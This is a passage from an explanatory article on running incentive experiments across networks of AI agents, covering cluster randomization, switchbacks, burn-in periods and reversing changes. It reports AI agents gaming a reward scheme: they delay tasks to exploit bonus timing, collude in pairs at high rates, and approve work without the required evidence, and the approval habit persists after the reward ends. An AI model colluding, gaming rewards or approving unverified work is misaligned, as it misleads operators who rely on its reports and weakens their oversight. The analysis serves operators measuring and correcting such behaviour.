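A cluster experiment reduces interference by keeping agents that compete in the same group. The operator divides the network into clusters, such as separate types of work, and randomly chooses which clusters get the bonus. If every cluster has its own 100 tasks, clusters with and without the bonus both complete 100, and the estimated effect is correctly zero. If a cluster with the bonus draws two tasks away from one without it, the comparison is 102 to 98, and the estimate is about 4 percent, which is still wrong but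 much closer to zero than 50 percent.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured interference bias on Airbnb. In one experiment, they randomized a higher platform fee by individual listing in a quarter of the clusters and by whole cluster in the rest. The individual test suggested that the fee reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing, but at least 19.76 percent of that estimate came from interference and disappeared under cluster randomization. Guests could avoid the listings with higher fees by booking others nearby, which they could not do if every host paid the same fee.

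Clusters make the estimate less precise, however, because a thousand agents in 20 clusters provide only 20 random assignments. Some networks also have no natural divisions, because the same agents take on every type of work. If the bonus depends on a buyer and a seller, the operator can instead randomise both sides and pay only when both are in the treatment group. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) compares two ways of analysing such a test. In its simplified market, the true effect lies between the two estimates.

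### Switchbacks and agents that remember

In a switchback experiment, the operator randomly chooses the old or the new incentive for each block of time and applies it to everyone, which avoids dividing the network. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride service that charges either $2 or $2.20 per mile and randomly chooses the fare again every 1,000 requests. A test with 20,000 requests then has only 20 independent assignments.

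Switchbacks can give misleading results if participants anticipate the next change. Suppose a network completes 100 tasks a day, and agents learn that a bonus will apply tomorrow. If they put off 10 of today's tasks, today's total falls to 90 and tomorrow's rises to 110. The bonus then appears to raise output by 22 percent, although it has only moved work from one day to the next. The operator should therefore keep the schedule secret, or at least make it hard to predict.

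The effects of one block can also carry over into the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) gives the example of a delivery platform that switches between sending the nearest worker and saving workers for places where demand will rise. Sending the nearest worker performs unusually well just after a switch, because the other method has left workers in good positions. A comparison that ignores this understates the benefit of saving workers.

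The standard remedy is to discard the data from a burn-in period after each switch. Hu and Wager show that this makes a long experiment much more accurate, because halving the error takes roughly four times as much data with a burn-in and about eight times as much without one. But their method assumes that the influence of the system's past gradually fades, which they note excludes effects that persist or build up.

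Agents with long memories can break that assumption. A switchback on Cahyono's colluding pairs would have compared episodes with the reward to episodes after it silently stopped. The collusion rates were 83 and 78 percent with GPT-6-Luna, and 100 percent in both cases with the other two models. The operator would have concluded that the reward had almost no effect on collusion, even though pairs that never had the reward did not collude. A burn-in of five episodes would not have helped, since GPT-6-Luna's rate in the pilot was the same in the second five episodes as in the first.

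Liu and Zhong offer a test of whether effects last longer than the operator assumed. If the test shows that they do, the operator should lengthen the burn-in or stop relying on the switchback. A negative result does not rule out longer-lasting effects, because a test with 20 blocks can easily miss them.

Agents that remember are better compared with agents that have never seen the new incentive. The operator can keep a few clusters on the old rule during and after the experiment. If the other clusters still behave differently after the incentive ends, the difference is an estimate of its lasting effect. Alternatively, the operator can save a group's state and run one copy under each rule. Both copies start with the same memories, and neither can take tasks from the other. But the copies deal with simulated customers and make no real payments, so a rule that succeeds in simulation should move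 to a limited live trial rather than a full launch.

### Making the change and undoing it

Before the change, the operator writes down a prediction, a date for checking it and a limit at which it will reverse course. It also needs to hold other rewards, rankings and model versions constant where it can. The right waiting time depends on how the incentive reaches the agents, and is much shorter for a prompt change than for selection. Waiting is also risky because the market may change in the meantime. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) makes this point about switchbacks, which need time to collect enough data but assume that the market does not change much while they run. Keeping some clusters on the old rule helps, because changes in the wider market affect them too.

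A lower average score after the change doesn't always mean the incentive failed. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two language models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90 percent of routine requests, but the new model succeeds with 70 percent of difficult ones and the old model with only 30 percent. Because the new model writes better drafts, people bring it difficult requests more often. Its overall success rate is therefore 81.1 percent, compared with 86.65 percent for the old model. Agents might likewise respond to a quality bonus by taking on harder jobs. An operator should compare results for each type of task and report how the mix has changed.

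Agents may not return to their old behaviour when the operator reverses an incentive change. Before making the change, the operator should save the agents' memories, prompts and model versions, along with the ratings and rankings that decide who gets work. It should also test the reversal by introducing and then withdrawing the new incentive on copies of the agents. If the copies don't return to their old behaviour, the change may be impossible to undo, and the operator should require stronger evidence before making it. Even a full set of saved states can't recover money that agents have spent or cancel promises they have made to outsiders, so the operator must also decide beforehand who will pay bonuses already earned and whether contracts signed under the new rule will stand.

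Suppose an operator finds that 40 percent of approvals arrive without the required evidence. In tests on copies, experienced agents keep approving after the reward stops, fresh agents don't, and both follow the rule when the message limit allows complete logs. The operator raises the limit in 10 of 20 clusters and changes nothing else for two weeks. It predicts that unsupported approvals will fall below 5 percent, and it will reverse the change if completed jobs drop by more than 10 percent, since reading full logs takes time. A third verdict, "not checked", would be a better fallback than the old limit because it would let agents pass work on without claiming to have verified it, whereas the old limit would make the rule impossible to follow again.
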